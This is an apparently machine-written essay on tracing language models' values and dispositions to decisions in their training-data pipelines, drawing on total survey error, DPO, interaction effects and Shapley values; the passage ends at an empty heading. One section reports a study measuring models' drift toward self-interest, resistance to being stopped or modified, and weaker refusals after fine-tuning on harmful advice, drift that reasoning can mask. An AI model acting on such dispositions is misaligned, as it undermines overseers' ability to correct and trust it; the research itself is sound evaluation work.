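# Tracing a model's values and dispositions to decisions in its data pipeline

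## Training pipelines and what counts as a model's disposition

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers gather a very large body of text and adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts that text well. They then train it further on examples and scores that show how it should answer people, rather than writing its behaviour down as rules. The data pipeline is the sequence of steps, or stages, that turns raw material into training data. Each stage involves decisions that could have gone otherwise, such as where to set a filter's threshold or what instructions to give the people who label answers.

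Some decisions in the data pipeline affect the finished model's habits and values, and it is often hard to tell which ones. The habit can be as harmless as frequently mentioning goblins, or as serious as tending to favor one side of a political question. Survey researchers have a similar problem, and their method, total survey error, divides an estimate's error among the steps that produced it. Applying that method to a model first requires knowing the steps in its pipeline and defining "habit" precisely enough to measure one.

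### One web page

Most leading developers publish little about their data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the pipeline behind a family of models in enough detail to follow a single page through it. Suppose the page is a forum thread in which tenants and landlords argue about rent control.

Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web, fetches the thread. A text extractor then pulls readable text out of the page's code, and someone has to decide which text to keep. Menus should obviously be removed, but it is less clear whether usernames and vote counts should be. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, compared three extraction methods under the same later filters. Models trained on text from the two dedicated tools scored at least 2.5 points higher on the study's benchmark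 than models trained on Common Crawl's own ready-made text.

Ettinger and colleagues next filtered 252.6 billion documents, dropping any that came from blocklisted spam or adult sites, were too long or too short, were repetitive, or contained no English. This left 38.8 billion. Our thread passes these filters, but the same argument in Spanish would be dropped for containing no English.

To deduplicate the pool, the Olmo 3 team first removed exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion. A third step removed long passages that recur across documents. From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept the most recently crawled one, so if the thread grew over the years, its latest version is the one kept. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a pipeline that keeps the copy from whichever source ranks higher on a configured list.

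Two classifiers (small models that sort or score documents) then label the thread. One assigns it to one of 24 topics, such as politics. The other scores its "quality". The team trained this second classifier to tell ordinary web text from good examples, which were chatbot conversations, instruction data and answers from a forum where people explain things simply, so a thread that reads like a patient explanation will probably score higher than one that reads like a quarrel.

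The last decision is how much of each kind of document to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression from mixture to test performance, and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. That mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software, which left a smaller share for topics such as rent control. Within each topic, they repeated high-scoring documents up to seven times and dropped low-scoring ones. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the cleaned pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix.

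Pretraining runs the model through the mix, about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts its parameters to make each actual next token more probable. Two shorter phases follow, one of which already includes instruction data, so the boundary between pretraining and later training is blurry.

The stages do not always happen in this order, and different teams may carry them out. *ReScraper* (2026) replaces the extractor and rule-based filters with one small model that extracts each page's text and then keeps, deletes, edits or rewrites it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers relied on the filters of existing datasets and did no deduplication of their own, so they inherited other people's decisions, including any whose effects nobody had checked.

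### One prompt

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Everything that turns it into a chatbot is called post-training. Suppose a user asked a chatbot "Should my city introduce rent control?", and the exchange ended up in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that is a source of prompts for Olmo 3.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with answers to imitate, so developers must decide whose answers to use. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers by older OpenAI models with new ones by GPT-4.1, so the model is trained to imitate whatever GPT-4.1 tends to say about rent control. For the version that reasons step by step, they used answers by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and filtered out examples with, among other things, an excess of "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains".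 This filter is an explicit decision about values, and it appears in the same list as filters for broken licences and excessive repetition.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The older recipe, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, first trains a separate reward model on such preferences and then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs no reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in a frozen reference copy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. If a model maximises a reward $r$ but pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the reference, the best possible model is

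$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Turned around, this makes the reward equal to $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete, which leaves a loss that one can minimise directly:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w)-d(y_l)]\big),\qquad d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

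Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $d(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer is under the model than under the reference copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the contrast between the two answers, so the choice of rejected answer matters as much as the choice of preferred answer.

Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs by taking preferred answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and rejected ones from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. Training a development model only to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The answers in such pairs also differ in unintended ways. Large models write longer answers, so models trained on these pairs become wordy. For chat prompts, the team therefore kept only pairs whose answers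 differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a score. Training then makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage, $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$, the amount by which its score exceeds the average for that prompt. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not an opinion on rent control, so in Olmo 3 another language model gives the opinion a score between 0 and 1, and the trained model moves towards whatever that judge tends to reward. People then choose which trained version to release, and for Olmo 3 they used benchmark averages, answer length and an informal "vibe test".

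### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. It is measured as a rate or a distribution, and a single output is one draw from that distribution. For example, the finished chatbot may favour rent control when asked about it once and not when asked again, because chatbots normally pick their words partly at random. A disposition is a value preference when the model tends to favour one side of a question on which people's values differ.

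A disposition differs from a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A chatbot may be able to argue both sides of rent control equally well and still take the tenants' side nine times in ten. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities, such as risk aversion or a readiness to give opinions beyond what they know, differed predictably in their performance on tasks.

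A model's description of itself is at most one piece of evidence about its disposition, and probably a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions gave stable, coherent descriptions of their own traits, but these only weakly predicted what the models did in behavioural tasks. The study covered models that do not reason before answering, so the gap may differ in newer ones.

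### Measuring a change in disposition

If a disposition is a rate, measurements of it are noisy, and a change from 0.4% to 0.9% may be only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by calibrating its instrument before relying on it. The instrument is a set of questions, each in six paraphrases, grouped by disposition. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or access beyond what its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 single questions test whether it refuses harmful requests. Another model sorts each reply into categories, one of which counts as aligned.

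Asking the same model every question twice gives a noise baseline, because the true difference between the two runs is zero. Across 40 model versions and settings, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance. Most of this noise came from the tested models' own randomness, so asking more questions would reduce it more than using a better judge. The smallest change the instrument can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, that is about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gives the aligned answer and roughly 6.5 to 11 for less consistent models.

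Kaplan then changed models by known amounts. Each model received 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers ran from 0% to 100%. The comparison is with the 0% version and not with the untouched model, because fine-tuning changes behaviour even when the advice is correct. Kaplan's results for self-interest, in percentage points, were:

| Harmful share | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
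|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The two Qwen columns come from the same fine-tuned parameters. When the model reasons before it answers, fine-tuning on data that is three-quarters harmful seems to have no effect, but with reasoning switched off, its rate of aligned answers is 30 points lower. Kaplan concludes that the model learned the new disposition and that reasoning keeps it out of the answers. Another reading is that the model has two dispositions, one for each setting. Either way, a claim about a disposition has to include the setting in which the disposition was measured.

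Many of the probes are questions about what the model would do, so the answers are uncomfortably close to stated opinions. A separate check of the model's behaviour showed the same split. On new medical questions, the fully harmful version of Qwen gave harmful advice 54% of the time with reasoning off and 7% with it on. But these are two small models, and both training topics were kinds of advice.

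A preliminary run shows how a single overall score can hide a large change in one dimension. Kaplan tested seven dimensions of alignment at once, and the fully harmful version's combined score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. That looks like no change, but the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. With equal weights, an 18-point fall in one of seven dimensions lowers the average by less than 3 points. The run was small, and a bigger one might have detected the 2.6-point fall, but the combined score still would not have shown where it came from. The 18-point figure was probably somewhat inflated, since Kaplan picked self-interest for further study because it had moved so much. On new questions, the fall was 12 points.

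### Three questions about any decision

Tracing a model's behaviour to a decision in its data pipeline involves asking whether the decision changed the data, whether that change affected the model, and whether it explains the particular behaviour. People often answer only the first question but write as if they had answered all three.

Counting records is enough to show how much filtering changed the data. Li (2026) reports in *L20-Edu-135M* that the filters and other checks for one training phase of a small model kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 candidate records, which is a large change. Li rightly doesn't credit any single filter with improving the model, because there is no matched model trained without that filter. This caution is less common than it should be.

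Answering the second question requires that matched model. *Dripper* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind. It trained one model on each of two sets of about 63 billion tokens, which came from identical Common Crawl snapshots with identical cleaning but different text extractors. The better extractor produced the better model. *Dripper* credits the quality of the extracted text alone. That claim is slightly too strong, because identical filters may keep different pages when they receive different text, so part of the gain could come from which pages survived.

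For the third question, the comparison has to cover the behaviour at issue and the rival causes. Kaplan's figures for harmful requests show how easily one can get this wrong. With reasoning on, the untouched Qwen refused 87% of them and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. It would be natural to blame the harmful advice for all 25 points. But the version trained on correct advice refused only 79%, so about a third of the fall may come from fine-tuning as such. (With 35 questions, that third is within the noise. With reasoning off, correct advice alone cost 31 points.)

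A data filter can change both the training data and the pretrained model without explaining a disposition users see in the released model. Suppose a company adds a filter against swearing, and it removes 40% of tenants' forum threads but only 5% of landlords' newsletters. The company pretrains one model with the filter and one without, then has both complete several hundred passages about housing disputes. The filtered model sides with landlords 58% of the time and the unfiltered model 50%, a difference well beyond the noise. Users later complain that the released chatbot, built on the filtered model, sides with landlords 70% of the time. The company puts the unfiltered model through the same post-training and also gets 70%. Labellers had been told to prefer answers that cite official documents. When the company withdraws that instruction and repeats post-training on both models, the figure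 drops to 51% for each.

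## Total survey error and its translation to training data

The company in that example found the responsible instruction by retraining its models without it. Survey researchers can rarely repeat a survey to see which step went wrong. Since the 1940s they have instead developed the framework of total survey error. In *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, Smith (2011) follows Judith Lessler in defining total survey error as the difference between the true value for the full target population and the value the survey estimates.

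### The errors in a survey

Smith points out that every major description of the framework since 1944 has sorted the errors differently. A widely used version, by the survey methodologist Robert Groves and colleagues, separates errors of representation (who is in the data) from errors of measurement (what the data record about them). Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) explain it error by error in *TED-On*.

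Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a city's adults oppose rent control, and draws people from a list of phone numbers. The list can cause coverage error if it leaves out adults without phones or includes businesses. Calling only some of the numbers adds sampling error. If the people who refuse to take part have different views from those who answer, there is also nonresponse error. Finally, the pollster may give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and any error that results from this weighting is adjustment error.

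A low response rate is not itself an error. Pennay (2014), in *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, cites a Pew Research Center study in which typical telephone survey response rates fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. Weighted surveys that included mobile phones still gave accurate results on most political, social and economic measures.

The measurement side starts with validity, since a question about "housing regulation" may not capture what people think of rent control. Response error can occur even with a good question, because people may misremember or give the answer that sounds respectable. Processing error comes later, for instance when a clerk codes "only for big landlords" as a plain no.

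Any of these errors can be systematic or random. Salganik's textbook chapter *The total survey error framework* explains the difference by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. Bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. If $\theta$ is the truth and $\hat\theta$ the estimate, the mean squared error is

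$$E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[(\hat\theta-E[\hat\theta])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\big(E[\hat\theta]-\theta\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}.$$

An unbiased survey whose estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points has a mean squared error of 25. A survey with a bias of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3 has a mean squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, so it is the better survey.

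A poll's reported margin of error usually covers only sampling error. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) notes that the public and the media fixate on this part, although questionnaire design, data collection and nonresponse adjustment contribute more error in many surveys. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) describes a study of election polls from 1998 to 2014 in which Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman found that total error was about twice what the reported margins implied. This factor of two does not apply to surveys in general. The post also quotes a reader's comment that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large non-random ones. A web crawl is a large non-random sample, so adding more pages reduces its variance but not its bias.

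Researchers mostly use the framework as a checklist rather than to measure error. Groves and Lyberg, in *Total survey error* (2010), write that most surveys do not estimate the separate components of error because doing so is too burdensome. They see the framework's lasting value in survey design, where researchers balance costs against errors. Pennay adds that calculating a survey's bias requires an unbiased estimate to compare it with, and anyone who had one would have little need for the survey. However, Roberts and Vandenplas, in *Estimating Components of Mean Squared Error to Evaluate the Benefits of Mixing*, computed mean squared errors for a range of estimates from an experiment that compared ways of collecting answers.

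### Matching survey errors to pipeline decisions

Most of the errors have a plausible counterpart in a data pipeline:

| Survey error | In a survey | In a data pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The phone list leaves out some adults | The crawl misses some sites and languages |
| Sampling | The pollster calls only some numbers | Filters select some documents and drop others |
| Nonresponse | People refuse to take part | Publishers block the crawler |
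| Adjustment | Weights count some answers more | Deduplication counts copies once, and the final mix repeats some documents |
| Validity | The question misses the idea behind it | A "quality" score or labelling instruction rewards something else |
| Response | People misremember or hide their views | A caption misdescribes an image, or a labeller misjudges an answer |
| Processing | A clerk miscodes an answer | An extractor drops part of a page |

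The captions may come from the web or be synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them to replace or supplement the text found with the image.

Some of these matches are only approximate. The errors from random sampling average out over repeated surveys, but a filter drops the same sort of document every time, so it resembles what Sen and colleagues call sampling bias, where the procedure gives some members of the list systematically lower chances of selection. A filter also relies on a measurement, the classifier's score, so a measurement error becomes a representation error when a wrong score leaves the dataset with the wrong documents.

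Deduplication is an unusual form of weighting because it has no benchmark. Survey researchers weight towards a known one, such as the census share of women. Deduplicating amounts to assuming that each distinct text should count once. This discards evidence of how common an opinion is when a thousand people repost a tenant's complaint because they agree with it, but not when one company pastes its press release on a thousand sites.

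The units also differ, because a poll collects one answer per person and a crawl collects documents. A landlord with a blog may contribute 400 pages to the crawl and most tenants none. The share of documents that express an opinion can therefore be far from the share of people who hold it, even if the crawler copies every page on the web.

### A worked sum

The course text *Total Survey Error framework* gives the example of an invented firm whose ten employees earn 1,475 on average. The firm's personnel list includes two people who have left and omits two who have joined, which raises the average on the list to 1,515. A random sample of eight people from the list averages 1,506. Five of the eight are women, although women are half the staff. Weighting the sexes equally corrects this imbalance but raises the estimate to 1,512, further from the true average. The list added 40, sampling subtracted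 9 and weighting added 6, for a total error of 37.

The errors add up to the total error only if each one is measured as the change from the previous step. The course text defines coverage and nonresponse errors this way, but it defines adjustment error as the gap between the weighted estimate and the population value. In the example, that gap is the total error of 37, so adding it to the other errors would count them twice.

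Training data allow the same bookkeeping. Suppose 50% of a country's adults oppose rent control, and a company wants the documents it trains on to match. All the figures here are invented:

| After this step | Share opposing rent control | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 50% | |
| Crawl | 56% | +6 |
| Filtering | 62% | +6 |
| Deduplication | 59% | −3 |
| Labelling | 64% | +5 |

The crawl overrepresents opposing documents because landlords' associations publish more than tenants do. The filter selects for polished prose and keeps 50% of the opposing documents but only 39% of the supporting ones. Deduplication then removes reprints of opposing newspaper columns, which make up 7% of the remaining documents. Labellers record which side each document takes, and the model trains on their labels. They mistake about one in eight supporting documents for opposing ones, perhaps because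 the tenants are sarcastic.

Write $s_0$ for the target share and $s_k$ for the share after step $k$. The error at each step is $e_k = s_k - s_{k-1}$, and

$$e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4 = s_4 - s_0 = 6+6-3+5 = 14.$$

The sum is correct whatever the intermediate shares are, because each is added once and subtracted once. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the division of the error is meaningful.

Squared errors do not add up like this. The squares of the four changes sum to 36 + 36 + 9 + 25 = 106, while the square of the total is 196. The other 90 comes from products of pairs of changes, which belong to no single step. To say that "filtering causes 30% of the squared bias", we would need a rule for dividing those products among the steps.

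Errors can also cancel. If the company stopped deduplicating because it causes a 3-point error, the share would stay at 62% until labelling and end at about 67%, and the total error would rise from 14 to 17 points.

### Earlier extensions beyond surveys

*TED-On*, the framework that Sen and colleagues built on total survey error, covers digital traces such as posts, likes and page views. Of the extensions, it is probably the closest to a web crawl. The platform takes the place of the phone list, and researchers can sometimes obtain everything on it, so they need no sample. But they lose control over what they measure, because nobody asked the users a question, accounts may belong to organisations or automated programs, and some traces cannot be linked to any account. Post totals may be hard to interpret, since the posts do not come from an equal number of independent people. *TED-On* is for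 estimating something about people and does not cover training a model.

Several extensions cover training, but only for supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with the outputs it should predict. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) presents one called Total Machine Learning Error. It applies the two sides of the survey framework to training, testing and use. Its main addition is a second population, the training population, which is whatever process generated the training examples. This may differ from the target population, to which people later apply the model. If the two differ, for example because the examples are five years old, even a perfectly representative sample of the training population does not correct the mismatch, and testing on held-out data from the same sample will not reveal it.

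Puts and colleagues assume that the inputs $X$ and the output $Y$ have a true relationship $Y = f(X;\Theta)+\epsilon$, with parameters $\Theta$ and random noise $\epsilon$. This assumption is reasonable for predicting a firm's turnover, but much less so for answering "Should my city introduce rent control?", which may have no true answer for the model to approximate. Puts and colleagues concede that survey errors are difficult to translate into machine learning, as Saidani and colleagues had argued earlier.

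Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) also use total survey error in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* to trace why predictions are uncertain. They argue that a model's flexibility does not help when the data lack a relevant variable or record it wrongly, so they reject the common view that errors in the model's form can be ignored if the model is flexible enough. In *Fares on Fairness*, Schenk, Kern and Buskirk (2025) apply total survey error and a generalisation of it, Total Data Quality, to predictive models that work less well for some groups than for others. Their paper, which they call a "thought piece", offers a way to organise the possible sources of unfairness in training data.

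*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates components of error, but for evaluating language models rather than training them. Its framework, Total Evaluation Error, splits the variance of a test result among the test items, the wording of the prompts, the judges (models that score other models' answers), their interactions and several smaller sources. In one demonstration, four chatbots answered 36 prompts from a safety benchmark, and three judges scored the 141 usable answers using several wordings of the judging prompt. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from disagreements between judges about particular answers and 12.4% from the wording affecting judges differently, so about 73% involved the judges. Wording by itself contributed less than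 0.5%.

That result is a concern for any measurement of a disposition that relies on a single judge. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each is projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The split covers only reliability, so it would not reveal an error that all three judges share, such as a mistaken idea of what is safe.

Shares of variance also depend on which alternatives a study includes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, Messing found that prompt wording and its interactions contributed 2.7% of the variance, and the questions contributed most of the rest. Messing left out a fifth wording, which did not tell models to answer with a letter and so led to many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Similarly, a study of data pipelines that compared a strict filter with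 a lax one, but only two nearly identical deduplication methods, could conclude that filtering matters more than deduplication.

None of these frameworks covers the pretraining of language models, and no published framework appears to. Most work linking the two fields applies language models to survey research. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers use language models to run surveys, and treats survey research's potential contributions to building the models as a future opportunity.

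Measurement error is also harder to define for pretraining than for supervised learning, because pretraining documents usually come without separate labels that could be right or wrong. A forum post that gives a false figure for average rents is accurate data if the aim is to represent what people write, but a measurement error if the aim is to teach the model about rents.

### The argument for tracing by stage

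Someone who wants to use total survey error to trace a model's behaviour back through its data pipeline needs four premises:

1. There is a target, a value that the data ought to match.
2. Each stage's error can be defined given the stages before it.
3. These errors add up to the total error.
4. Errors in the data carry over to the model's behaviour.

Errors in the data add up, which follows from the arithmetic of the worked sum. Their effects on a trained model may not, because the model's response to one change in the data may depend on another. Only experiments with trained models can settle whether the errors carry over to behaviour. Researchers can use the data alone to examine whether a target exists and how each stage's error is defined.

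A survey has a target population because somebody chose it before the survey began. Developers of general-purpose models rarely choose one for their training data. For opinions on rent control there are many candidates, including the adults of one country, everyone who writes in English, the chatbot's future users and housing economists. If 80% of housing economists opposed rent control, the final 64% in the worked example would be 16 points too low measured against them, instead of 14 points too high.

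Even a copy of the entire web would not settle the matter, because a chatbot will have to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Puts and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, about a machine that makes bolts and packs them in boxes. Counting the defective bolts in one box is different from estimating how many the machine tends to make. A complete crawl would be like one full box.

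Even in surveys, there isn't always a single true value. Smith gives the example of the 2008 General Social Survey in the United States, in which 25.4% of respondents wanted more spending on "welfare" and 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor". Smith suggests that the questions were about related but different things, in which case the gap is variation and not error. Smith compares this with the boiling point of water, which really is lower in Denver than at sea level. One could instead say that at least one of the questions mismeasured the public's view.

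The objection that a corpus has no agreed target is correct, but a company can still find out which stages after the crawl tilted its data. Replacing the 50% target with the economists' 80% changes only the crawl's contribution, from +6 to −24. Filtering, deduplication and labelling still contribute +6, −3 and +5. The company needs a target to judge whether a tilt is a fault and to assess the crawl.

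Where a target exists, it is specific to one quantity and one use. *Total Survey Error framework* explains that survey error is a property of a single statistic, not of the survey as a whole. The use matters because an error that does harm in one use may help in another. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) argues that if the goal is prediction, errors in the training data should arise in the same way as errors in the data the model will later receive. A chatbot whose users make typing mistakes should probably be trained on some, although an analyst counting words would want to correct them.

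A related objection is that developers make many of these choices on purpose. The Olmo 3 team meant to drop adult sites and to filter out certain political values, so it seems perverse to call the result an error. Survey researchers, however, do not use "error" to mean a mistake. Groves and colleagues, as quoted by Sen and colleagues, say of sampling that "one error is deliberately introduced". But the comparison with sampling is limited. Pollsters sample only because they cannot afford to call everyone, whereas the Olmo 3 team would leave out the adult sites even if computing were free. Excluding those sites is therefore part of the target.

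Whether an effect of a choice counts as an error depends on whether the developer wanted that effect. The filter in the worked example was meant to remove bad prose, and nobody wanted it to remove tenants from the data. If the company's target is well-written text with opinions in their original proportions, the 6 points are an error even though the filter was deliberate, but they are not an error if the company wanted fewer tenants. The target therefore depends partly on the company's intentions, which companies seldom write down in such detail.

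Each stage's error can be defined given the stages before it if the dataset is saved before and after every stage. Developers can then read the documents that a filter dropped, whereas pollsters usually cannot find out what the people who refused to answer would have said. However, the size of the error depends on the stage's input. The filter that kept 50% of documents opposing rent control and 39% of those supporting it raised the opposing share by 6 points, from 56% to 62%. If 90% of the crawl had opposed rent control, the same filter would have raised that share by only 2 points.

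The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. A company that refuses to use a certain tenants' forum can tell its crawler not to visit the forum, or it can crawl the forum and delete it afterwards. The final dataset is identical, but the loss counts as a coverage error in the first case and a filtering error in the second. Survey error categories can also be hard to separate. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* describes undercoverage and nonresponse as distinct in the framework but often connected in practice, and Smith notes that interviewers who help select respondents blur the line between interviewing and sampling errors.

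Some pipelines do not have the required sequence. ReScraper's single model extracts, filters and rewrites a page in one step, so there is no intermediate dataset to compare. In Olmo 3, the document weights depended on test results from later in the pipeline. One can still calculate how much the chosen mixture changed the share of an opinion, but the tests are part of the reason for the change. The developers of OPEN-1B started from datasets that others had already filtered, so they would need those teams' discarded documents to separate the effect of the crawl from that of the filters.

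## The effect of one stage: definition, interaction and estimation

A company that saves its data before and after each stage can calculate how a filter changed the data. To find out how the filter changed the model, it has to know how the model would have behaved without it. Statisticians write such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes. Let $Y$ be the rate at which a disposition appears in a model's answers, $Y(1)$ its value if the pipeline includes a certain stage, and $Y(0)$ its value if it does not. The stage effect is

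$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0).$$

A company that has trained one model knows only $Y(1)$. It can find $Y(0)$ by training another model, or try to estimate it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply this definition to phases of training such as pretraining and fine-tuning. In their $Y(0)$, the skipped phase leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and all later phases go ahead.

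### Skipping a stage and replacing it

Comparing training with and without a stage makes sense when the stage is optional, such as a round of fine-tuning on medical questions. It is much less useful for a stage that every model needs. A chatbot without pretraining would produce gibberish, so pretraining has an enormous effect on every disposition, but knowing this does not help anyone choose between two web crawls. Most decisions in a data pipeline are about how to do a stage rather than whether to do it, so the relevant effect is $Y(a) - Y(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two ways of doing the same stage.

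The two comparisons can give different numbers. In Kaplan's test, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered the refusal rate by 25 points compared with skipping fine-tuning, but by 17 points compared with fine-tuning on correct advice.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied why harmless fine-tuning makes models more likely to help with harmful requests. To test whether any further training does this, whatever the data, they kept the questions from two ordinary instruction datasets and replaced the answers with ones written by the model being trained, a small Llama model. Fine-tuning on its own answers left the model much less harmful than fine-tuning on the original ones, so the main cause seems to be the content or format of the answers.

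Replacements are also possible within pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two branches of 50,000 steps from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), one trained only on natural text and the other on a mix that included 7% instruction data. The branch with instruction data scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. Since both branches were equally long, the instruction data presumably replaced some natural text, so the difference is the effect of the swap.

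A filter raises the same problem. If a company switches off a filter that drops half its documents, it can either train for twice as long on all the documents or train for the same time on a sample of them. These are two versions of $Y(0)$, and they may give different effects.

Later stages also complicate the definition because their data can depend on earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model trains on its own answers, so skipping an earlier stage changes the training data. The earlier stage's effect includes the results of this change if the company lets it happen, and excludes them if the company reuses the old data. Zhang and colleagues exclude them in their retraining experiments, where the data for each stage are fixed in advance.

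### When each change needs the other

Suppose a company introduces a new filter and a new labelling rule, and its chatbot starts telling people with housing problems to see a lawyer. The company trains all four versions of the model (the figures are invented):

| Pipeline | Answers that recommend a lawyer |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 10% |
| New filter only | 12% |
| New labelling rule only | 14% |
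| Both changes | 40% |

Perhaps the filter favours law firms' websites. The model learns to refer people to lawyers, but rarely does so until labellers start to reward referrals.

If the effects added up, both changes together would give 16%. The interaction is the part that the separate effects leave out:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{filter}} - Y_{\text{rule}} + Y_{\text{neither}} = 40 - 12 - 14 + 10 = 24.$$

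Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale. Suppose each change alone raises a rate from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. If the company makes both changes and the odds are multiplied by 2.25 twice, the rate will be 36%. That is 6 percentage points above the 30% expected from adding the two effects, so there is an interaction in percentage points but none in log-odds. The choice of scale can't explain the 24-point interaction in the lawyer example, because multiplying the odds there would give a rate of only about 17%.

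It is natural to ask how much of the 30-point increase comes from each change. There are several ways to answer:

| Method | Filter | Labelling rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each change to the old pipeline | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Remove each change from the new pipeline | 26 | 28 | 54 |
| Add the changes in pipeline order | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Shapley values | 14 | 16 | 30 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they apply to different questions. A company that wants fewer referrals to lawyers should look at the effects of removal. Removing either change lowers the rate, to 14% or 12%, so the company can keep the one it prefers.

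Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. One imagines the members joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds on joining, and takes the average. For $n$ members with value function $v$, member $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of members who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The filter adds 2 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, which gives 14.

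*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four conditions that only this division satisfies. The shares must sum to the total, a member who never changes anything must get nothing, and interchangeable members must get equal shares. If one goal is the sum of two others, each member's share for that goal must be the sum of that member's shares for the other two.

These conditions are attractive for paying people who supply data but less useful for predicting what a model will do. Removing the filter would lower the rate from 40% to 14%, a drop of 26 points, but the filter's Shapley value is 14 points. A reader who took that value as the effect of removal might expect the rate to fall only to 26%, and no change to this pipeline has an effect of exactly 14 points.

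Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Data Value* that Shapley values average over orders in which a pipeline cannot run, such as those that put a service before the data it works on. Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, keeps contributions in their documented order and averages only over the orderings of those that enter at the same point. In the lawyer example, this gives the filter 2 points and the rule 28.

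The objection is convincing when one contribution cannot exist without another. For example, images can't be captioned until someone has collected them. The objection is weaker here because the company can apply the labelling rule to a model pretrained without the filter, which is how it got the 14%. The filter receives only 2 points because it comes first, although removing it would undo 26 of the 30 points.

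The order of operations can also be a decision. *ShapleyPipe* (2025) calculates a separate value for each operation at each position in a data-preparation pipeline, which accounts for operations that help only if they come early.

### When either change is enough

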